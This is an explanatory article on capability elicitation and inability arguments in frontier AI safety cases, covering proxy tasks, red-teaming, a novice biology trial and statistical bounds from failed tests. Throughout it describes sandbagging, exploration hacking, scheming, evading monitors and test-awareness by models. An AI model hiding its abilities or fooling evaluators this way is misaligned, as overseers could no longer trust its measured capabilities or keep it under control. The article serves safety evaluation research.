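# Capability Elicitation and the Claim That an AI Model Cannot Cause Serious Harm

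## What an inability argument claims

An inability argument claims that an AI system is safe because it could not cause a particular serious harm, even if someone tried to make it do so. A developer might argue that its chatbot would give no significant help to someone trying to make a bioweapon, and that the company can therefore release it without special precautions. The evidence for such a claim comes mostly from tests that the system fails. But a system can fail a test either because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not manage to bring it out. Capability elicitation is the effort to make a model perform as well as it can on a task, so that the result puts an upper limit on what the model could do in use.

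Inability arguments usually form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other safety-critical industries, such as aerospace and car making, have used them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable general-purpose models and divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough"; the paper's example is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds,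 such as who can use the model, how and for how long. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

### Four kinds of safety argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments an AI developer can make into four kinds, and illustrated them with reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the AI system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, just as an infant who cannot walk could not steal even an unguarded diamond. A control argument is that restrictions such as monitoring or isolation prevent harm from a system that might be dangerous if left alone, as jail stops the robber. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could do serious harm but consistently behaves well, like a robber who does not steal. A deference argument relies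 on the word of a credible AI adviser, as the diamond's owner might believe the head of a security firm who calls it safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to lean on these arguments in roughly that order as systems grew more powerful.

An inability argument is the most demanding of the four in one respect, because it must hold in "any realistic setting." That includes unmonitored servers, plentiful computing power and even the public release of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A developer that points to its monitoring software or chatbot filters is making a control argument instead.

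### The six premises

The standard inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues set it out, has six premises:

1. A red team (people who play the part of the attacker) has identified the strategies by which users, or the AI systems themselves, could cause the unacceptable outcome if nobody restricted the systems.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the harmful act, such that a system that cannot do the tasks cannot carry out the strategies.
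3. The systems cannot do the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune them for the purpose, for example on demonstrations by humans.
4. Fine-tuning reliably elicits whatever ability the systems have to do the proxy tasks.
5. The systems will remain unable to do the proxy tasks throughout the deployment window, the period for which the safety case applies, even as they learn or as people modify them.
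6. The red team is sufficiently competitive with users and with the AI systems at finding harmful strategies.

In one of their illustrations, the outcome to avoid is an AI system that acquires destructive power on its own. The system's strategy is to survive and copy itself on the internet, at a profit, until it has built up significant funds. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, using a web browser and no human help. The reasoning is that a system that cannot open an account will not support itself online.

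This argument could be wrong in several ways. The system might earn money in a way the red team never thought of. It might have failed at the sign-up form because the testers gave it a clumsy browser. Or it might fail today and succeed in six months, when someone publishes a better browser.

In logical form the argument is short. Let H stand for "the system can cause the harm", let each R be a route to that harm, and let each P be ability at the proxy task for that route:

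- If H, then R₁ or R₂ or … or Rₙ.
- For every route, if Rᵢ, then Pᵢ.
- For every route, not Pᵢ.
- Therefore, not H.

The argument is valid, so any doubt about its conclusion must be about its three premises. The first requires a complete list of routes, so the red team must be as inventive as the people it stands in for. The second depends on the design of the proxy tasks, which has its own problems. The third, "not Pᵢ", requires that the system could not do the task. Testers observe only that it did not do the task under the conditions they tried, so elicitation has to justify the inference that it could not.

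Two of the six premises are therefore directly about elicitation. One is that the systems fail after fine-tuning, and the other is that fine-tuning reliably brings out ability. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, much like an experienced cook spending a week making only sushi. If the sushi is still bad at the end of the week, that is better evidence of what the cook can do than a first attempt would have been. Clymer and colleagues called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers, the gold standard for inability arguments, but conceded that the assumptions behind it were not well understood.

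The premises about the deployment window and the red team also partly concern elicitation, but by other people and at a later date. Much of what users add to a model is a scaffold, the software around it (tools, memory, prompts, retries) that lets it work through a long task as an agent. Clymer and colleagues did not expect any red team to find the best scaffold for a task. A developer can address this by showing that the model is a long way from being dangerous, or by watching scaffolds improve and withdrawing the model if they bring it too close to being dangerous. Withdrawal works only if nobody has stolen or published the weights, so it depends on security, which the strict form of the argument was meant to do without.

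Developers train the chatbots they sell to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal is not evidence of inability. Testers avoid this problem by using a helpful-only model, a version that its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches. One is to prompt a helpful-only model, which is convenient because the same version can be used for many different tests. The other is to fine-tune a model separately for each dangerous task.

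*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, in which testers try to get the system to do the dangerous thing under realistic conditions, from indirect ones, in which they show that it lacks some skill the dangerous thing requires. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is indirect. It concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the case rests on two claims. The first is that a misaligned AI would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. The second, based on proxy tasks, is that the model lacks at least one of the two. Testers making an indirect argument do not have to stage the harm,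 but they must also prove that the missing skill is indispensable.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes the difference between "did not" and "could not" more precise by distinguishing between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A system exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if at least one reasonable prompt leads it to exhibit the capability, where "reasonable" rules out prompts that in effect supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

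A model can easily have a capability that it does not show. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models had the knowledge to answer better, and a different introduction would have elicited it. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor when a prompt exists that would elicit it but that party does not know the prompt.

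The definition also shows why a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A tester can prove that a model has a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but proving that the model lacks it requires establishing that no reasonable prompt works, and nobody can try them all. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) likewise argues that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, while a failure sets no upper bound. Even a success is limited evidence, since a system that does well on a test set may do better or worse on messier real-world tasks.

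Barnett and Thiergart's main illustration comes from computer security. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. This difference of 95 percentage points is an elicitation gap, the distance between a model's measured performance in a test and the best performance obtainable from it. The example covers one model on one benchmark, and Barnett and Thiergart chose it because the jump was dramatic, so it shows how large a gap can be but not how large gaps usually are. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports broader research. In that research,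 techniques such as better prompts, external tools and choosing the best of several answers improved performance by as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because no principled method exists to tell whether elicitation has reached the best a model can do. Taken strictly, that would defeat inability arguments. Clymer and colleagues rate the maximum strength of these arguments as strong, provided the developer shows a large margin between what the model does and what would be dangerous. Their example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that struggled to write a coherent page, though they would still want the margin shown. The two positions differ on whether an inability argument must be certain. No finite set of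 tests rules out a hidden capability, but when the visible capability is tiny, a hidden one has to be large to matter, and an argument about risk can allow for a small remaining probability. That probability becomes much harder to accept as the visible capability approaches the dangerous level.

Barnett and Thiergart also concede that when the worry is human misuse, a developer need only consider what humans could get out of the model, so a red team that outdoes the likely attackers is enough. That may not be enough if the AI system itself acts against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester found.

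Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of "possess" covers any capability that a person could extract by prompting or that a misaligned model could use by itself. They deliberately exclude capabilities that fine-tuning could easily add. This definition suits a model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers and cannot train further. It is too narrow for a model with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune, and for the strict inability argument, which is meant to hold even if anyone can fine-tune the model.

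### Capability thresholds, and why developers began with inability

An inability argument must define how much ability would be too much. A capability threshold does this by fixing in advance the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 worked this way. Anthropic (2026) describes its commitments as conditional. If a model passed a certain level, for example in biological knowledge that could help someone make dangerous weapons, the company would introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft of the weights. Under the policy, existing protections were enough for models below that level.

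A developer whose policy sets capability thresholds already has most of an inability argument. The developer argues that the model is safe to release because tests show it is below every threshold. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case must also justify the thresholds by explaining why a model below them poses no unacceptable risk.

Early safety cases relied on inability because the models of the time were weak and developers were already running capability tests under their safety policies. Methods for the other three kinds of argument were far less mature. In 2024 AISI held that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests therefore sufficed. Buhl and colleagues observed that the system cards published alongside new models arguably made inability arguments already, without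 using the term. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, spells out this implicit reasoning by breaking down the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability into sub-claims, each with its evidence.

Specialists in older safety-critical industries consider this a weak basis. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the case for their safety. In their view, an AI developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing alarming has skipped most of the work. The criticism applies most strongly to inability arguments, whose evidence typically comes from a model that already exists. Developers can answer that they do not choose a model's abilities the way an engineer chooses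 the thickness of a turbine blade, and often discover them only by testing. That is true and explains why the tests matter so much, but it does not make a model's failure on a test more conclusive.

Neither Clymer and colleagues nor Buhl and colleagues expected inability to last as the main argument. Clymer and colleagues rated its scalability as weak because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Buhl and colleagues expected systems to cross the thresholds eventually if progress continued. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described frontier models as increasingly capable of carrying out cyberattacks autonomously and warned that most risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case. The position is less clear in biology. Anthropic reported in February 2026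 that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but the tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either.

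## How test tasks are chosen to stand for real harm

A developer cannot let someone try to cut off a city's water supply to find out whether its model would help, so it has to rely on proxy tasks. Choosing a task to represent the attack, and then judging what the model's failure on that task implies about the real attack, takes several steps. Any of them can be wrong even if the testers run the test perfectly.

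### From a feared attack to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* works through the steps for hacking. One branch of its argument runs like this, from the broadest claim down to the evidence:

1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
2. It poses no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks, meaning those that use techniques attackers already use.
3. The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting security flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water supplies.
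4. On two sets of practice exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, the model cannot bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's score.
5. In each test setup, the measured score stays below the apprentice's.
6. The evidence for this is the test results, independent reviews of them, and records of how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability.

The step from the first claim to the second leaves out novel attacks, because nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has thought of. A separate branch covers these by having the developer watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This branch relies on the developer's response, so it is not strictly an inability argument, and it may require a company to withdraw a product that earns it money.

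The third claim contains a risk model, which specifies who attacks, by what means and against what target. The non-expert might be a data analyst or engineer who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Developers who follow the template test at least the easiest risk models, which require the least sophisticated skills, because an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be worrying under the others.

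The exercises in the fourth claim are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the tester hides a string of characters in a computer system and the contestant has to break in to find it. They are easy to mark, and testers can make them as hard as they like. But they are adequate proxies only if failing them implies that the risk model is of no concern. To show that, a developer has to justify the passing score and show that the exercises resemble the steps of a real attack, or at least predict success in one. Ideally, researchers set the passing score by giving the same exercises to non-experts and apprentices who have only a search engine, because without that comparison they can't tell whether a score is low.

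The template also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence. Two of them concern the choice of exercises. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to pick exercises the model does badly on, and scoring skills separately may understate what the model can do by combining them. For both problems, the template suggests having outsiders check the selection.

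Testers can then watch people attempt the exercises with the model's help, which is called a human uplift study, or let the model attempt them as an agent, with or without hints. Both setups matter because an attacker with some technical skill might get better results by building an agent than by typing questions into a chatbot. The amount of elicitation required depends on the risk model. A test meant to rule out help for a non-expert with $1,000 needs less than one meant to rule out help for a government.

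The template treats each claim as true or false, though its creators suggest that probabilities would be more accurate. If the argument needs ten independent claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. If any of them is false, the developer no longer has a good reason to call the model safe, though it may still be safe.

### Testing the whole act or one missing part

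*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) applies both a direct and an indirect inability argument to the same hypothetical deployment. The work was led by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In the paper's example, a company uses an AI agent internally to prepare training data for other models. The risk is that the agent secretly corrupts the data so that a customer's invoice-processing model sends payments to an account the agent controls.

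In the direct test, the company simulates the deployment and instructs the agent to carry out the attack. In this invented example, the agent succeeds about half the time, so the company cannot claim that the agent is unable to cause the harm.

The indirect test checks whether the agent can scheme at all. According to Balesni and colleagues, a system that can scheme must be able to realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, then think of a response and carry it out, such as playing along for the time being, evading the oversight, or changing the overseers' goals. They also distinguish scheming that is visible in what the model writes, scheming that it disguises in its writing, and scheming that happens entirely inside the model. A model capable only of the visible kind may still be safe if somebody reads everything it writes. In the example nobody does, and the model passes most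 of the tests for visible scheming, so the indirect argument fails as well and the company has to rely on monitoring instead.

They express the overall risk as a product:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

An indirect argument is meant to show that the first factor is close to zero, and a direct argument that the last factor is. Either is enough, because a product is small whenever one of its factors is small enough.

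The indirect route is attractive because a model that lacks one skill cannot carry out any plan that depends on it, including plans the testers never imagined. But serious harm may not require the skill, and Balesni and colleagues give an exception to their own argument. A malicious person could train a model to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions, and the model would not need to reason about its overseers. A developer relying on scheming inability therefore also has to show that nobody has tampered with the training data, or that such tampering could not lead to serious harm.

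The same pattern appears in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, which considers a model that might manipulate a company's employees. Its developer can show that the model consistently fails tests of manipulation, or that it lacks situational awareness, strategic planning or theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want. All three abilities are also useful in ordinary work, and developers have commercial reasons to improve planning and the understanding of users, so a model that lacks one of them may not lack it for long.

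### Stealth and situational awareness in the Gemini models

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind tested for severe harm indirectly, by measuring two skills that such harm would require, stealth and situational awareness. Its researchers had argued that a misaligned model would need both skills to do severe harm in any of the three ways they considered, which were sabotaging code, research and decisions. The stealth tasks give a model an objective to reach without arousing the suspicion of whoever is checking on it. The situational-awareness tasks require the model to work out facts about its own deployment and use them.

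According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational-awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks, though elsewhere the report counts five stealth tasks. The testers gave the model a scaffold for planning and reflection and 50 attempts. It scored broadly the same as the Gemini 2.5 models, with gains on some situational-awareness tasks and a much lower score on one stealth task. Google concluded that the model was still below the level at which the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

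The conclusion had therefore held for one more generation by November 2025, but on thin evidence. Four stealth tasks are a small sample, and Google called the approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Yet the company relied on the result when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's own experts accepted that this could affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios and that Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. Those figures measure the models' tendencies rather than their abilities. The models also sometimes recognised that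 a scenario was a test, which is a form of situational awareness.

The November tests are not evidence about later models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) presented in February as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. In April, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked" capability level, a tier below the thresholds for severe harm. If a model reaches this level, Google can no longer rely on the inability argument, so it will periodically assess the remaining risk, considering the model's tendencies and the company's defences, and will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if necessary.

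### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to test whether a model helps novices is to give it to them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial that did this. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory attempting five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. Participants received no protocols or training in the techniques.

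The researchers' primary endpoint, named in advance, was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

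The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

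The study is also evidence about the particular models its participants used. They began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in August, about two weeks before the study ended. Those models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools specialised in biology make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis, so one obstacle the AI group faced may already be smaller.

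The participants had to elicit the models' capabilities themselves, and many did it badly. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Whether this is a flaw depends on the risk model. If the feared attacker is a novice alone with a chatbot, clumsy prompting belongs in the test. If someone more skilled could prepare prompts, software or a step-by-step interface for the novice, the trial underestimates the danger. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was easier than reality in one respect, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

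### How proxies go wrong

A proxy is too easy if a model can pass it and still be unable to help with the harm. Benchmarks of biological knowledge seem too easy as proxies for helping novices. Leading models outperform experts on some of them, yet the novices in the trial gained little in the laboratory. Google's older hacking exercises also proved too easy. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the twelve hardest, and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven. Google had already commissioned thirteen harder exercises that simulate complete multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish, and Google cited that result in deciding that the model was still below its threshold.

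A harder proxy makes a pass more alarming but a failure less reassuring. A model that cannot complete a whole attack might still complete three of its four stages and leave the last to a human. Google's definition of the danger includes such partial help, so interpreting the thirteen failures requires checking how far the model got. Similarly, the central tasks in the laboratory trial were so hard for novices that hardly anyone finished them with or without AI, so the primary endpoint could reveal little of any help the AI gave. Growing cells, however, was much easier for the internet group than the researchers had expected, which shows that experts can misjudge the difficulty of proxies in both directions within a single study.

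The third kind of failure is a proxy that tests the wrong route to harm. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven exercises, two of them through shortcuts that the designers had not intended. These were only exercises, and Google counted both as solved, but a real attacker can find unintended routes too. Some real attack methods are also classified, so a developer may never learn of them unless a government helps.

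Testing the easiest risk model can also miss a route to harm. Outside testers told Google that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users in chemistry and biology, but that it was minimally useful to less trained users and sometimes hindered them. If that pattern is common, a study of novices will find little benefit even though the model already helps a more dangerous group. The template's assumption that a model useless to beginners is unlikely to give worrying help to more skilled users would then be wrong, at least in biology.

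The developer bears the burden of unneeded safeguards when a proxy is too easy, whereas most of the harm falls on people outside the company when a proxy is too hard or tests the wrong route and a dangerous model passes as safe. Because the developer usually chooses the proxy, its incentives favour the second kind of error.

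## When a failed test is evidence that a model lacks a capability

When a model fails all of a developer's well-chosen proxy tasks, this is evidence that it lacks the capability only if a model with the capability would probably have passed. Redwood Research sets out what a developer must show before treating a failure as a limit on what the model will do in use.

### Standing in for the attacker and for the model

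A model that fails a test could still cause harm later, either because someone gets more out of it than the testers did or because it does more on its own than it did in the test. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation, one for each danger. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could achieve by prompting the model, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if real use brought out dangerous behaviour that the test did not.

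A company might worry about backdoors, hidden ways into a program, in the code its AI agent writes. If it fears a corrupt employee, testers can play the employee and try to make the agent write good backdoors. If it fears the agent itself, that test isn't enough, because the agent might write clumsy backdoors when testers ask for them and better ones in real work. The testers then need a version of the model that behaves as badly as the real one could. In both cases, the company tests a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the person or model it doesn't trust.

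Whether a red team is a good stand-in for human attackers depends mostly on how its labour and skill compare with theirs. Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team is probably larger and more skilled than the terrorists, but it would be a poor stand-in for a national intelligence agency. Developers can't make this comparison when the risk comes from the model's own behaviour, so they need an argument about why the model performed as it did.

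Redwood Research makes either kind of argument only for a stationary deployment, where the model and its surroundings do not change. Without that condition, the red team would have to outdo people using methods not yet invented. A developer can hire more people than a few terrorists can muster, but not enough to match the whole field of machine learning. It can instead treat a changing deployment as a series of short, fixed ones and repeat the tests as conditions change.

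### The argument for prompting a helpful-only model

A developer that tests a helpful-only model by prompting needs three claims to hold:

1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform in the test.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of them.
3. The model is unlikely to underperform in any of the remaining ways.

Redwood Research's list includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do, and harm aversion, a reluctance to do dangerous tasks that remains after helpful-only training. It also includes imitation of humans. For example, a model asked to fool a detector that reads its internal states might write what a puzzled person would write, even though it could have worked out how to fool the detector.

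Helpful-only training can remove a behaviour only if the behaviour shows up during that training. Harm aversion probably does, as long as the training includes some dangerous tasks. Sandbagging may not, because a model could hide only the few abilities that matter most to it and try its best at everything else.

The third claim is the weakest, because it has to cover whatever helpful-only training could not reach. More prompting does little to support it, since a model that is hiding an ability can keep hiding it when the prompts change. Redwood Research thought that models of the time could barely reason their way to sandbagging, and that prompting was therefore enough. That assumption is harder to rely on now. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which two Claude models appeared to underperform to serve a goal they had acquired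 in training. Mahran also proves, within a simplified mathematical model, that no behavioural test can distinguish a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one from a model that really is weaker. But real imitation is rarely perfect, and the proof does not cover fine-tuning, which changes the model.

### The argument for fine-tuning on the dangerous task

Capability-specific fine-tuning needs two sets of dangerous tasks. The developer trains the model on one set and measures it on the other. A low score on the test set is convincing if three claims hold:

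1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises underperformance.
3. Where the training penalises underperformance, it removes it, and the improvement carries over to the test tasks.

Redwood Research gives an example of how the claim about matching behaviour can fail. Developers split ten dangerous tasks at random into five for training and five for testing, and one of the test tasks is collusion, meaning secret cooperation between AI systems. A model that hides only its ability to collude does its best in training and then fails the collusion task. A random split would solve this if there were thousands of dangerous tasks, but developers rarely have that many. Putting collusion in both sets creates a different problem, because training may teach the model to collude when the aim was to find out whether it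 already could.

Whether training penalises underperformance depends on the source of the training signal. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations rewards a model for resembling the demonstrators. If the model can outperform them, or does best with methods no person would choose, this training pushes it towards worse performance. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent that learned to work at a human pace might score lower. Human graders cause a similar problem when they cannot tell the model's best attempt from a mediocre one.

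Careful demonstrators can delay this problem. A person can spend a week preparing a demonstration of something an agent does in five minutes, so a model has to be far better than humans before demonstrations hold it back in general. But it may reach that level in one particular skill much earlier. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that identifies the owner of an anonymous account from the writing style and uses this to convince a monitor that it is not in a test. A tester in a hurry would be unlikely to think of demonstrating that.

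Training that penalises sandbagging can probably remove it, because "do badly because this is a test" is a simple line of reasoning that a model can unlearn from a few examples, much as it can unlearn refusals. However, if a model sandbags on only one task in a large training set, the penalty is very small, so training may not remove the behaviour.

When a model is trained on human demonstrations, the claim about the training signal is the weakest of the three. A developer can write more tasks to match the training more closely to the test, but demonstrations become less adequate as models improve. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem when software can score the attempts, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. The third claim then becomes the weakest, because a model that avoids making good attempts leaves nothing for the training to reward, which is called exploration hacking.

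### What sixty failures in a row rule out

Even a model that is trying its hardest can fail by chance. As an illustration, suppose that testers let a model attempt an attack 60 times, that the attempts are independent, and that every one fails. Let p be the model's chance of success on a single attempt. The chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

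(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the model succeeds in no more than 4.9% of attempts, which sounds reassuring. But an attacker may try more than once. At 4.9% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

So 60 failures in a row don't rule out a model that would almost certainly succeed for an attacker who keeps trying. They also don't rule out a model that would never succeed, because the upper bound is the highest success rate the results leave open, not an estimate of the model's true rate.

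*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the general formula for the upper bound on the success rate per attempt. After n failures and no successes, the bound at confidence level c is 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n). At 95% confidence, 29 failures bring the bound below 10%, 299 bring it below 1% and 2,995 bring it below 0.1%. Keeping an attacker's chance of succeeding in 100 attempts below 1% requires a bound of about 0.01% per attempt, or about 30,000 failures. Testers whose attempts are no better than the attacker's therefore need about 300 failures for every attempt the attacker will make.

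These numbers assume that the attempts are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that testers usually write prompts in families, so if one prompt fails, its near-copies probably will too. If the 60 attempts came from six families of ten prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be equivalent to roughly 32 independent attempts, and the bound would rise from 4.9% to about 9%. An expert who adapts each attempt to the result of the last has run only one trial, however many prompts they write. The formula also sets no limit on the success rate of methods the testers left out.

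Testers can learn more from a small sample by recording more than pass or fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful output, including prompts whose sampled answers were harmless. They found that the highest probabilities grew predictably as the number of prompts increased. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so it cannot forecast the effect of better prompts.

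### How far a failure should lower the odds

The upper bound applies to how often a model succeeds at an attack. A reviewer may instead want to know how likely the model is to have the dangerous capability at all, given that it failed the test. That probability depends on how likely the reviewer thought this was before the test and on the detection rate, which is the probability that the elicitation would reveal the capability if the model had it.

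In another invented example, the reviewer starts out 30% sure that the model is capable. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 300 would be capable. If the detection rate is 60%, the test reveals the capability in 180 of them and misses it in 120. The 700 incapable models also fail, assuming none passes by luck. So 820 models fail, and 120 of them, about 15%, are capable. If the detection rate is 95%, the test misses only 15 capable models, and about 2% of the models that fail are capable.

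Bayes' theorem gives the same result as a formula. If π is the reviewer's initial probability and d is the detection rate:

P(capable, given a failed test) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

The starting estimate matters as much as the detection rate:

| Initial probability that the model is capable | After a failure, detection rate 60% | After a failure, detection rate 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.3% |
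| 30% | 15% | 2% |
| 80% | 62% | 17% |

If a model almost certainly lacks a capability, its failure on a mediocre test can be as reassuring as failure on an excellent test by a model that might have the capability. Failing the same test therefore becomes less reassuring as models approach a capability threshold.

Reviewers can often make a rough initial estimate of how likely a model is to have a capability from how earlier models performed. They usually don't know the detection rate, which is the chance that the test would reveal the capability if the model had it. The science of elicitation has to estimate this rate. Without it, a list of the prompts, tools and hours that went into a test does not show how strongly a failure suggests that the model lacks the capability.

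A test can miss a capability because the testers made too few attempts or because their method could never have worked. If a model succeeds on 1.5% of attempts, the 60 attempts from the earlier example would reveal the capability only about 60% of the time, though an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time. More attempts would solve that problem, but they would not help if the testers' scaffold made success impossible, since it would fail every time. For the same reason, running a test with a 60% detection rate twice raises the rate to 84% only if the two runs miss capabilities for unrelated reasons.

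Kaur recommends measuring the detection rate with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Testers apply their usual procedure to this model and record how often it reveals the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Password-locked models, which researchers train to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, can serve as positive controls. A positive control is informative only if the tested model resembles it. If the tested model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, the measured rate will be too high.

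How informative a failed test is also depends on how often incapable models pass it. Suppose that 90% of capable models pass a test, but so do 85% of incapable ones. A failure then lowers a 30% estimate that a model is capable only to about 22%. If incapable models always failed, it would lower the estimate to about 4%. The detection rate alone can therefore make a test look much more informative than it is.

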